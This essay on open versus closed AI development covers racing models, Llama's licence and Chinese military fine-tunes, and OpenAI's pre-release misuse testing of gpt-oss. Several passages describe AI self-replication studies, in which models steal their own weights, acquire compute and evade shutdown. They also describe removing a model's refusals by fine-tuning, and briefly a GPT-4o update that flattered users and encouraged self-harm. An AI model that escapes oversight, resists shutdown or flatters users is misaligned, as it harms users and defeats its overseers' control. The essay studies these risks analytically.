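Alexander's essay, which had appeared six days after OpenAI's launch, opens with a parable. In it, the elites of the 1920s fear that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invent a bomb that anyone can make from the parts of a Model T car. A small mistake in building it blows up half the planet. They send instructions to every household, and within a week people have blown up both hemispheres.

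Altman and Levy had talked about Dr. Evil, who would use AI to do harm. Alexander replied that if anybody managed to control the first superhuman AI, even Dr. Evil, that would be better than we have any right to expect. He was more afraid of the carelessness of Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Good is willing to spend years testing, so she would lose any fair race to Dr. Amoral. Her only hope is that the best researchers join her and give her a lead. If she publishes her work as she goes, Dr. Amoral can download it and skip the tests.

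The argument relies on two assumptions, both of which Alexander stated. The first is a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from the level of a cow to far beyond human intelligence in about a month. He pointed out that evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but humans took only tens of thousands of years to get from spears to nuclear weapons. Perhaps, then, a few basic principles are enough for cow-level intelligence, and the rest is mostly a matter of adding computing power.

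The other assumption is that a powerful AI is hard to control. A program follows its code, which often differs from what the programmer intended. Google Maps has occasionally directed drivers over the edge of a canyon, and Google could fix the error. An AI more capable than its makers might resist a fix, and tests on a system as intelligent as a cow might not reveal how a superhuman one would behave.

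Alexander agreed that OpenAI's plan makes the most sense if takeoff is slow and control is easy, but he thought the danger it averts in that case is modest. Microsoft once looked unbeatable and then lost ground to Apple and Google, and a government can break up a company that grows too strong. A company could defeat the US military before anyone noticed only if its AI improved very suddenly, which is when open release is most dangerous.

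This last step is clever, but it treats the government as the remedy. For anyone worried about military control, the government may be the owner to fear, and a slow takeoff gives it plenty of time to acquire the technology legally. A company can also gain great power without defeating an army, by becoming the only supplier of something everyone needs. Alexander did consider a company taking over the world. He said he'd prefer constitutional government, but that a corporate takeover wasn't on the same scale as human extinction. That ranking is reasonable if the chance of extinction is substantial, but it could change if the chance is very small.

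He has since expressed more sympathy for the other side. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he wrote that open weights are the only way for an AI to truly be the user's property, and that they could make the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". He weighed this against their use for hacking and terrorism.

### Hibbard's reply

Hibbard answered the essay in March 2016. On takeoff, he argued that the first human-level AI would need so much computing power that only a few institutions could build one. Because they would be racing each other, the winner would already be using its computers efficiently, leaving little room for a sudden jump. He also repeated his 2008 point that a new mind needs time to learn. Finally, he noted that connections per neuron rise with brain size in mammals, which suggested to him that adding neurons to an artificial brain would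 become difficult.

The comparison with brains has held up poorly. GPT-2 had essentially the same design as its predecessor but over ten times as many weights, and scaling kept working for its successors. Hibbard was right about the cost, however, which is why OpenAI's leaders had to stop relying on donations.

Hibbard answered the objection that Dr. Amoral could download the code much as he had in 2017. He said governments could detect a secret project and, if public opinion was strongly enough against secrecy, stop it. But that requires a government to act before Dr. Amoral finishes, so it relies on the slow takeoff that Alexander doubted. It also fails if the secret project belongs to the government.

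Hibbard expected even a slow takeoff to lead to "a world shaped by a few large AIs" rather than many of similar strength. He reasoned that an institution with a good AI would use the profits from it to buy a better one, leaving latecomers further behind. If he was right, Altman was also wrong to hope that many AIs would hold each other in check. Hibbard and OpenAI's founders both defended openness, but he wanted it so that the public could watch the few large AIs, while the founders hoped that no AIs would become so dominant.

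He responded to Alexander's faith in regulation by arguing that companies could easily capture the regulators because AI is so complex. He most feared an AI that subtly persuades people in conversation and through artificial peer pressure, because it would be a natural extension of advertising. As an example of secrecy, he cited Volkswagen, which could misrepresent what its emissions software did because the code was a trade secret.

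Finally, Hibbard raised a strong objection to secrecy itself by asking how anyone could know that Dr. Good was really good. Alexander stipulates in his parable that she is careful, but in practice every laboratory claims to be careful, and outsiders need some way to check.

### Bostrom on different kinds of openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had influenced Alexander, tried to separate these issues. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016; published in *Global Policy* in 2017), he judged that greater openness would probably be good for society in the short term. Many people can use the same algorithm at once, so giving it away lets more people benefit, and companies that build on it compete with each other. He also noted that laboratories have selfish reasons to publish, since scientists want recognition and prefer employers who let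 them have it, an account that fits OpenAI's private e-mails well.

He found the long-term effects much harder to judge, because advanced AI raises two separate problems. The control problem is how to make an AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that whoever has the AI uses it for the common good. Openness helps with the political problem by making a monopoly less likely, but it may worsen the control problem by bringing competitors closer together. A project that is two years ahead can spend a year on safety and still finish first, but a project that is two weeks ahead cannot.

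How much openness shortens the lead depends on what a laboratory shares:

- **Science.** A rival that reads about a method still has to implement it and pay for the training. Publishing speeds up the whole field and shortens the leader's advantage, but some of it remains.
- **Source code.** This removes the delay of implementation. If the code is for a finished AI, anyone with the hardware can run it at once. For today's models the same is true of weights.
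- **Capabilities.** A laboratory can reveal what its systems can do without revealing how. This helps governments and the public prepare, but may also encourage rivals to hurry.

Bostrom was more positive about sharing safety techniques and disclosing a project's goals. Both seem good in the short and long term, since a careless developer is less dangerous with a better safety method. He also noted that people could disagree about openness because they care about different generations. Faster progress benefits people alive now, some of whom will otherwise die before advanced AI can help them. Someone who cares mainly about the many people who might live later would accept a long delay for a small increase in safety.

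On this account, it would be consistent for OpenAI to publish science in 2016 and stop as its systems became dangerous, as Sutskever's e-mail proposed. But the developer itself decides when to stop, and by then it may have billions of dollars at stake in that decision.

### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already turned the worry about racing into mathematics in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Four quantities matter:

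- Capability, *c*, is a team's skill, a random number between 0 and *μ*.
- *μ* is the largest possible capability. The higher it is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
- Safety, *s*, is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 for none to 1 for complete.
- Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 for not at all to 1 for as much as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. The teams are in equilibrium when none could do better by changing only its own level of safety.

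Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The other team can overtake only by reducing its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is also roughly what winning would be worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. It will hold back as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, which means *s* can be no greater than Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if its lead is larger than the enmity.

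For example, suppose *μ* is 1, enmity is 0.8, team A has a capability of 0.7 and team B has 0.5. A's lead is 0.2, so it chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. B chooses 0.05, which ties it with A. In the model, the more capable team wins a tie, so A wins, and its AI has a 75% chance of causing a disaster. A would like to be more careful, but then B would overtake it.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability but not the other's. In equilibrium, each chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*), so A's safety level is 0.7/1.8, or about 0.39. A lowers this to 0.25 if it learns that B is close behind, but raises it to 0.625 if it learns that B is far behind, with a capability of 0.2. Knowing a rival's position therefore reduces safety when the race is close.

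If neither team knows its own or the other's capability, both choose a safety level of *μ*/(2*e*), or full safety if that is more than 1. The table gives the average chance of disaster over all possible pairs of capabilities, with *μ* still at 1.

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 0.8 | 37.5% | 63% | 59% |
| Enmity 0.4 | 0% | 52% | 35% |

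Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that the danger grows as the teams know more. It does rise from the first column to the second, but in this two-team case it falls slightly from the second to the third, because some leaders learn that their lead is big enough for them to be careful. Real laboratories already know a good deal about their own capability, so the second change is the relevant one for them. The model is therefore a weaker argument against openness about capabilities than it first appears.

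It is a better argument against publishing science. If A's publications let B close half the gap, A's lead falls from 0.2 to 0.1, its safety level halves to 0.125, and the chance of disaster rises from 75% to 87.5%. But the formula also includes enmity, which a defender of openness can use. If each team trusts the others to share the benefits of winning, losing is less painful. If the same publications also reduce enmity from 0.8 to 0.4, the two effects cancel and A's safety level returns to 0.25. Brockman had something like this in mind in November 2015, when he hoped to shift the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company".

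More competitors make the race more dangerous. If five teams know nothing and enmity is 0.8, each chooses a safety level of 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%, twice the chance with two teams. Attempts to prevent sole control of AI have added teams to the race. OpenAI's founders created it because they feared that Google's laboratory DeepMind would win, and Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". After falling out with OpenAI, he founded another competitor, xAI, in March 2023, according to OpenAI's timeline of the dispute.

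In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project with similar values that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Keeping the promise would remove one competing team and most of the enmity. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, noted that the new principles do not mention the promise, though the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. Altman instead wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further.

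The model includes no government that could impose rules and no way for teams to make and verify agreements. In the model, every team knows exactly how risky its choice is, but real developers disagree about the risk, and the one that most underestimates it has an advantage. Safety slows every team equally, so the model cannot represent Bostrom's point that sharing safety techniques would help. The race also happens only once, with a single winner and no accidents that teams can recover from. This fits Alexander's hard takeoff much better than a series of gradually improving models.

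### Many developers, and copies that nobody can recall

Openness could lead to loss of control even without racing, because developers who are in no hurry also make mistakes, and open release increases the number who can make them. If each of 50 developers has an independent 1% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, compared with 1% for a single developer.

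Defenders of openness can dispute both numbers. Public scrutiny should make everyone's systems safer, and a secret project may be more dangerous than average because outsiders can't point out its mistakes. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski (2026) similarly argues that "Safety is error correction", as in medicine and aviation, and that more of the best researchers should be able to work on the risks. But even if scrutiny reduced each developer's risk from 1% to 0.2%, the total risk for 50 developers would still be about 10%. For the total to match the single project's risk, scrutiny would have to make each developer about fifty times safer, or the single project would have to be much more dangerous than assumed.

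The calculation also assumes that one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. Altman originally argued that it isn't, because the other AIs would contain the one that went wrong. In a slow takeoff this is plausible, and developers would learn from the failures. Aviation became safe this way, but engineers could ground a faulty aircraft. A developer who finds a flaw in downloaded weights can publish a better version but cannot make anyone install it.

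The problem would be worse if the AI could spread by itself, an ability that two studies tested in part in 2025. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that 11 of the 32 systems they tested could create a working copy of themselves. Some used models small enough for a personal computer. This was the easier part of the problem, because the systems already had access to a suitable machine. In *RepliBench*, Sid Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute divided the whole process into 86 tasks, including getting money and computers, stealing weights and surviving on a new machine. The best of five leading models passed many of the tasks but had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the models,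 which are now more than a year and a half old, was a credible threat yet, but that they were improving rapidly.

Neither study shows that an AI would try to escape, or that open release makes an attempt more likely. A closed model could also steal its own weights, but its developer can watch for this and, if they notice in time, switch the model off in one place. An open-weight model may be running in thousands of places, and some of the people running it may not want to switch it off.

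A secret project has the opposite weakness, because only insiders can stop it. OpenAI has tried this kind of internal check. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. The board used its strongest power in 2023, when it dismissed him as chief executive. He was back within days, and two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. Whether or not the dismissal was justified, a board that cannot keep a chief executive out after dismissing him probably could not stop a dangerous project that he and the investors want to finish.

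That is a reason for outside checks, but these need not involve publishing the weights. A regulator with the power to inspect a laboratory and halt its work could in principle restrain Dr. Good without equipping Dr. Amoral. Hibbard objected that the regulator might be captured, and for military AI it might answer to the same government as the army.

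## Llama: a downloadable model whose licence barred military use

While OpenAI was becoming more secretive, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, became the best-known developer of models that anyone could download. Its Llama language models had open weights but were not free software, because Meta's licence prohibited some uses, including military work. Llama is therefore a good test of whether a company can give a model to almost everyone and still keep it from armies.

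### From a leak to a public licence

Meta announced the first Llama in February 2023, in four sizes from about 7 billion to 65 billion weights. It sent the weights only to researchers who applied for them, and only for non-commercial use. About a week later someone posted a link to all the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down but could not retrieve those that people had already downloaded. By the end of March the programmer Georgi Gerganov had written llama.cpp, which could run the smaller models on a laptop, and university researchers had fine-tuned Llama into chatbots such as Vicuna.

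That July, Meta offered Llama 2 to anyone who accepted its licence, including most businesses. The table lists Meta's main Llama releases since then and the changes in their terms.

| Release | Who could get the weights | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (July 2023), Llama 3 (April 2024) | Anyone who accepted the licence | No military use, and no training of other AI models on the outputs |
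| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Anyone who accepted the licence | Outputs may train other models, if "Llama" begins their names |
| Llama 3.2 (September 2024) | Anyone who accepted the licence | EU companies and residents get no rights to versions that also handle images |
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | Anyone who accepted the licence | The military and EU restrictions remain |
| Muse Spark (April 2026) | Nobody outside Meta | Closed model |
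| Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Anyone | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows any use |
| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Anyone who accepts the licence | Free for many developers, with some commercial conditions |

Meta calls the Llama terms a "bespoke commercial license" in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. The terms prohibit much more than military use. For example, an electric company may not use Llama to manage a city's power grid, because Meta forbids its use in operating critical infrastructure. A government agency or researcher can ask Meta to allow a forbidden use, and Meta considers each request individually. Meta therefore kept the kind of power over users that the free-software movement opposes.

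### Why Meta gave Llama away, and why it stopped

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained his reasons for giving Llama away in an open letter in July 2024. Meta makes its money from advertising and does not depend on selling access to models, so giving one away costs it much less than it would cost OpenAI. Zuckerberg also resented Apple's limits on what Meta can build for the iPhone, and did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. If enough developers adopted Llama, the tools they built for it would become the industry standard, and Meta could use them too. This has partly happened, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists Gerganov's llama.cpp among the programs that can run the company's newest open model.

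None of these reasons commits Meta to openness if its circumstances change, and by 2025 they had. Llama 4 disappointed many developers. Meta paid about $14 billion for a large stake in the data company Scale AI and put its founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI laboratory. In April 2026, Meta released the laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, without its weights. Meta used the model in its own products and offered a private preview to selected partners. Fortune (2026) noted that this made it more proprietary than the models Meta's rivals sold to the public. Meta said that it hoped to open future versions. The Next Web (2026) suggested that Meta withheld the weights because a company trying to catch up does not want to hand its technical advances to competitors. This is plausible, since releasing Llama for free made sense mainly as a way to weaken rivals' products, and Meta now hoped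 to match them.

In August 2026 Meta partly returned to open releases with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that runs on a personal computer. On the same day, in *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg called balance of power "the foundation of safety" and rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. He also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) quotes him as saying that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 had forbidden developers to distil those models.

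Muse Spark Open followed in October. It has 816 billion weights, uses 42 billion of them at a time, and fits on two high-end Apple desktop computers. But Meta had recently launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. According to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Meta has not published performance figures for Wonder, so outsiders cannot tell how far behind the open model is, or how much the open model adds to the balance of power that Zuckerberg wants.

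Kitson suggests that another reason for opening some models is that the European Union's AI Act excuses truly open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks. That could apply to Glimmer, but it is doubtful for Muse Spark Open, whose licence has commercial conditions.

People who already had Llama lost nothing when Meta changed course, but they waited sixteen months for another open model in the line and had no say in whether Meta would release one. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's voting shares, so the future of the best-known open-weight models in the West depended largely on him. Openness may serve his commercial interests again for years, but advocates of open development who fear concentrated power can hardly rely on that.

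### The GPU project's clause

Other developers had tried to use a licence to prevent military use long before Llama. In August 2006 a small project called GPU (short for "Global Processing Unit") added a ban on military use to the GNU General Public License, the main copyleft licence for free software. Gasperson (2006), in *New 'No Military Use' GPL For GPU*, explained that GPU let people link their personal computers over the internet into a makeshift supercomputer.

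The clause adapted the first of science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. It forbade anyone to modify or run the program "to harm any human being" or, through inaction, to let a human come to harm. Tiziano Mengotti, one of the program's two lead developers, told Gasperson that open-source systems can steer warplanes and rockets, and he wanted to forbid this. He admitted that some people would think the idea too idealistic, but compared it to the ban on commercial use of amateur radio, which almost every operator obeys.

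The comparison with amateur radio is not very encouraging, because radio operators transmit where others can hear them and need a permit that the state can revoke, while an army can run a program on its own computers without anyone outside knowing. The wording would also have caused trouble, since an army defending a city could claim that it was preventing harm and that the second half of the clause required it to act. Mengotti's colleague René Tegel, who was Dutch, also had doubts. He thought his country's army wasted lives and money, but he was grateful that the Allied armies had freed the Netherlands from the Nazis.

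The developers soon dropped the clause. Members of the Free Software Foundation had asked them to reconsider, or at least to stop using the GNU licence's name and preamble. The foundation owns the copyright in the licence's text and does not let altered versions keep the name. In news posts on the software directory Open Hub, the developers announced that they had withdrawn versions 0.910 to 0.934 and issued the next one under the unmodified GNU licence. Changing the name would have satisfied the foundation, but SourceForge, which hosted the project, accepted only software that met the Open Source Definition, which rules out restrictions on use. GPU was too small to pay for its own hosting. Ten years later, the GPU Development Team's *GPU, a Global Processing Unit* (2016) still listed a file containing the anti-military licence, with a note that it did not apply to the code.

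The developers gave up the clause under pressure from other programmers and because they depended on a free web host, so nobody learned whether such a clause could restrain an army.

### The arguments for and against restricting use

Stallman told Gasperson in 2006 that he opposed the GPU clause but did not consider it "entirely vacuous", so people could not dismiss it as legally void. In his later essay, he was less sure that such clauses are enforceable. Free-software licences rest on copyright, and he thought using copyright to control what people do with a program stretches it dangerously. Few readers would want a book's publisher to decide how they may use the information in it.

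Stallman's main objection to licences that restrict how software is used would apply even if courts enforced every clause. People disagree about which activities are wrong. The animal-rights group PETA proposed a licence that would forbid using software to hurt vertebrates, which would rule out some medical research that Stallman supports. An operating system contains hundreds of components by different programmers. If each programmer banned whatever they disapproved of, users would have to check every licence before starting a task, and most would probably switch to proprietary software. Stallman also thinks developers have no right to this power, just as someone who sells pens has no right to control what people write with them.

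The argument about accumulated restrictions is persuasive for operating systems but weaker for language models, because a user often needs only one model and so has only one list of forbidden uses to read. The argument about rightful power applies equally to both.

BigScience, an international collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, released the 176-billion-weight model BLOOM in July 2022 under a licence that forbids thirteen kinds of use. The forbidden uses include giving medical advice, spreading falsehoods to harm people, and predicting for the police whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who passes on the model, or a fine-tuned version of it, must pass on the restrictions too. The licence has no general ban on military use.

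The restrictions reflected what BigScience knew about its model. Language models often state falsehoods confidently, which makes their medical advice dangerous, and the developers were better placed to know this than most users. In 2022 few countries had laws specifically about AI, so a licence could forbid harmful uses that were still legal. Stallman's point that a licence need not forbid what the law already forbids does not apply to these uses. A licence also gives a cautious employee something to show a manager who wants to use a model recklessly.

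Defenders of BLOOM's licence can point out that copyleft also depends on the courts. Companies that broke the GNU licence have had to comply after copyright holders sued them. But copyleft applies when someone distributes a program, whereas BLOOM's licence applies when someone uses a model. Anyone who buys a router can check what software is inside it, while using a model often leaves no public trace. BLOOM's licence should therefore work less well against organisations that work in secret, such as armies, than against those that sell products openly.

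### ChatBIT

In 2024, the public learned that researchers linked to the Chinese military had fine-tuned Llama into a chatbot called ChatBIT. It was meant for military dialogue and open-source intelligence (gathering information from public sources). Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, traced it to the Academy of Military Sciences, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The Chinese paper on ChatBIT had six authors, including university researchers, some of them from the Beijing Institute of Technology.

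They started from the version of Llama with 13 billion weights. Cheung calls this a Llama 2 model, but also says that Meta introduced it in early 2023 and trained it on a trillion tokens (fragments of words). Those details fit the first Llama, which Meta had offered only to approved researchers before the leak. By the time the story broke on 1 November 2024, Meta had released several stronger generations.

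According to Reuters, the researchers trained ChatBIT on only about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, told Reuters that this was a "drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used for most models. The comparison is misleading because trillions of tokens are used to train a model from scratch, and the researchers were fine-tuning an existing one. The developers of Vicuna fine-tuned a Llama model of the same size on about 70,000 conversations. The small dataset may mean that ChatBIT was a modest project, but it also shows how little data an army has to add once someone else has paid for the main training.

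The paper compared ChatBIT with Vicuna. ChatBIT scored higher on BLEU and ROUGE, two standard measures of how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, but a wrong answer can still score well on these. In one published example, ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna got the answer wrong. In another, ChatBIT gave a fuller explanation of a Chinese measure of how much a weapon adds to fighting strength. This is weak evidence of military value, because Vicuna was a general chatbot without military training, the authors chose the examples, and both questions were the sort that someone could answer using a good reference library.

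The authors thought ChatBIT was ready to answer military questions, analyse situations and support operations. But they did not say that anyone in the PLA was using it, and neither Reuters nor Cheung found evidence that it was in service.

Cheung found other Chinese papers on more worrying subjects, though the work was just as far from battlefield use. Engineers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned maker of military aircraft, used Llama 2 in a simulation of air combat. Llama selected the general settings for jamming an enemy's radar, and a second AI system, which learned by trial and error, adjusted the jamming from moment to moment. Together, the two systems raised the simulation's score for successful jamming by about 25 to 31%. Researchers at Norinco, a Chinese weapons manufacturer under US sanctions, explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training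 exercises. Police researchers in the city of Yueqing were studying whether such models could summarise incident reports and set priorities for officers.

The two defence companies' papers are a clearer test of the licence than ChatBIT, because Llama 2 was the version Meta released to the public with its list of forbidden uses. Cheung concluded that the restrictions were "paper tigers". That seems right for China's defence industry, though published papers cannot show whether other military users read the licence and decided against Llama.

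Llama's limitations caused the Chinese researchers more trouble than its licence did. They complained that it lacked military knowledge and had been trained on too little Chinese text, so they had to collect data and fine-tune it. Stallman allows developers to decide what a program can do, but not how people use it. By that principle, a developer could leave military material out of a model's training data. But 100,000 records were enough to fill part of the gap in Llama, so omitting the material would at most delay an army.

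### Permission for the US military

On 4 November 2024, three days after the story about ChatBIT, Meta announced that US defence and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Its partners included the weapons manufacturer Lockheed Martin and the defence technology companies Palantir and Anduril. Amazon and Microsoft would help with hosting. Meta soon extended the permission to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

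heise online's *Metas Llama is used for military purposes* reported the announcement and the Chinese papers together. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that open-source technology had for decades helped the United States build the world's most technologically advanced military. The timing suggests that Meta wanted to answer the criticism over China, but arrangements with so many companies must have taken longer than three days to make.

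Five months later, Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* still prohibited military uses, warfare and espionage. Only the governments and contractors that Meta had approved were exempt, and anyone else who wanted to use Llama for defence work had to ask. A restriction that looked like a moral objection to war had become a way for Meta to choose which armies to support. Readers may well approve of the choice, since Meta is an American company and the allies it chose are democracies, but neither the public in those countries nor the developers who had built on Llama had any formal part in it.

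### Who could enforce the ban

Even without enforcement, Meta's ban probably restrained American defence contractors before November 2024, because they have legal departments, American courts can reach them, and they would not want a dispute with a supplier over software in a weapon. The licence also restrained small firms and public bodies that had no interest in war but worked in another forbidden field, such as running a power grid. It therefore mainly affected law-abiding organisations in countries where Meta could sue.

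Meta could do almost nothing against the PLA. It told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorised, but it would have had to sue China's army in Chinese courts, which is the situation in which Stallman expected licences to fail. Meta also had no way to look for violations. It confirms that it cannot see a downloaded model's inputs or outputs unless users share them. Outsiders discovered ChatBIT because its authors published a paper, and a more secretive project could have used the same weights without anyone noticing.

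The leak made Meta's legal position even weaker. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* treats anyone who uses the model as having agreed to the policy. Someone who downloads leaked weights from a stranger may never have seen any terms, so Meta might have to rely on copyright instead. It is unclear whether copyright protects weights, because a training process produces them, not a human author.

Only Meta could enforce the ban. If a soldier used Llama to help choose a target, the people living at the target would have no claim under a contract between Meta and the army. They also could not object when Meta granted an exception. This is a serious weakness for anyone who fears their own country's armed forces, because a government has many ways to persuade a company at home. Meta gave permission without any public sign that the US government had forced it to.

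Llama's release prevented exclusive control of at least that model. Chinese and American military researchers could both use it, as could journalists, universities and other countries' armies. This has had few known consequences. The Chinese projects produced papers and simulations, and China's armed forces no longer need American weights because Chinese companies now publish strong models of their own.

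Meta seems less concerned about Chinese users than it was in 2024. Wang told reporters that he expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open, and Kitson reports that he sees foreign adoption of its core principles as a good thing. Muse Glimmer's Apache licence has no list of forbidden uses, so it does not bar the PLA from using the model.

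## gpt-oss: testing an open model for misuse before release

Meta relied on a licence to keep Llama from harmful uses. OpenAI expected some people to ignore any terms and remove the safeguards from gpt-oss, so before releasing it in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure what they would gain. It concentrated on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two versions.

OpenAI would have no way to correct a mistake after releasing gpt-oss. That April it had updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this rollback with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Some armed forces have also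 tried it.

### The worst-case study

Developers of open models had usually reported how often the published version refused dangerous requests, which is little help in predicting what an attacker could do after changing the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes tests on altered copies of gpt-oss that were kept private. The researchers first trained a copy until it refused almost no requests, which left its general abilities intact. They then trained copies to be as good as possible at biology or at hacking.

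OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. James Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, complains that developers often leave such assumptions unstated, but OpenAI stated them. Its imagined attacker was far more capable than most criminals, which was sensible because one skilled group could alter the model and then share it with people who have no skill.

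OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions behind the tests. The first was whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to what OpenAI calls High capability, which in biology means giving novices enough extra help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below this level but had treated its newer ChatGPT Agent as High. The second question was whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

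Four of the biology tests covered practical knowledge that laboratories rarely write down, errors in written procedures, the stages of creating a biological threat, and experiments that had gone wrong. For the last of these, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write up procedures they had used that were not available online. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

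| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten practical knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Stages of creating a threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Failed experiments | Worse | Clearly better than the others |
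| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |

The test on creating threats shows why OpenAI had to alter the model. The published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered copy scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%. The altered copy scored below the experts at finding errors in procedures.

For hacking, the researchers used capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into deliberately flawed software to find a hidden piece of text. They trained the model on 264 contest problems, then tested it on harder ones meant for professionals and on five simulated networks that an attacker has to get through step by step. The training barely helped, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. No model, including o3, got through any of the networks without hints. The altered gpt-oss often managed its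 time badly or gave up on promising approaches, and training on hacking problems does not fix such general weaknesses. The researchers estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts at each problem to solve 75% of the professional set.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI judged that the release would add little risk and went ahead.

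### What the comparison could not show

OpenAI gave the extra biology training only to its own model. This strengthens its conclusion about open-weight models, because the others would probably have improved with the same training, and gpt-oss would then have added even less. The comparison with o3 is more doubtful. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that answered everything, which the public never had, to represent the most that a determined person might get from the public version. But OpenAI can watch for such people and close their accounts, so gpt-oss could match the unrestricted o3 and still give attackers something new.

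The researchers also admitted that they might have missed some of the model's capabilities. They used a fairly small training dataset and simple tools, and they did not put back the dangerous texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for work on weapons, and none involved a novice using the model, although OpenAI defines High capability in biology by what novices can do.

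In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel object that OpenAI measured gpt-oss against a standard that keeps changing, under its own rules and without outside oversight. OpenAI had postponed the release in July for more testing, and SecureBio saw some of the results, but no outsider had the power to stop the release. Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

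Later models have made the comparison out of date. James Zhang notes that by December 2025 DeepSeek had an open-weight model that scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 on many reasoning tests. In November 2026, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used the newer Kimi K3 as its baseline, to test whether Reflection's own model, Beam, gave a novice more help in planning to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial at least involved real people, though they only made plans on paper, and Reflection acknowledged that it was too small to be statistically significant.

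gpt-oss itself therefore adds very little risk today, because an attacker can download something stronger. But the tests offer no reassurance about the stronger models. The hacking results have dated especially badly, since little more than a year later another OpenAI model had found the 948 flaws in Linux.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, brought this idea into the debate. They compared open models with closed models or older technologies such as web search, so a model that repeats what Wikipedia says about a germ adds almost nothing. They proposed that anyone assessing a danger should take six steps:

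1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
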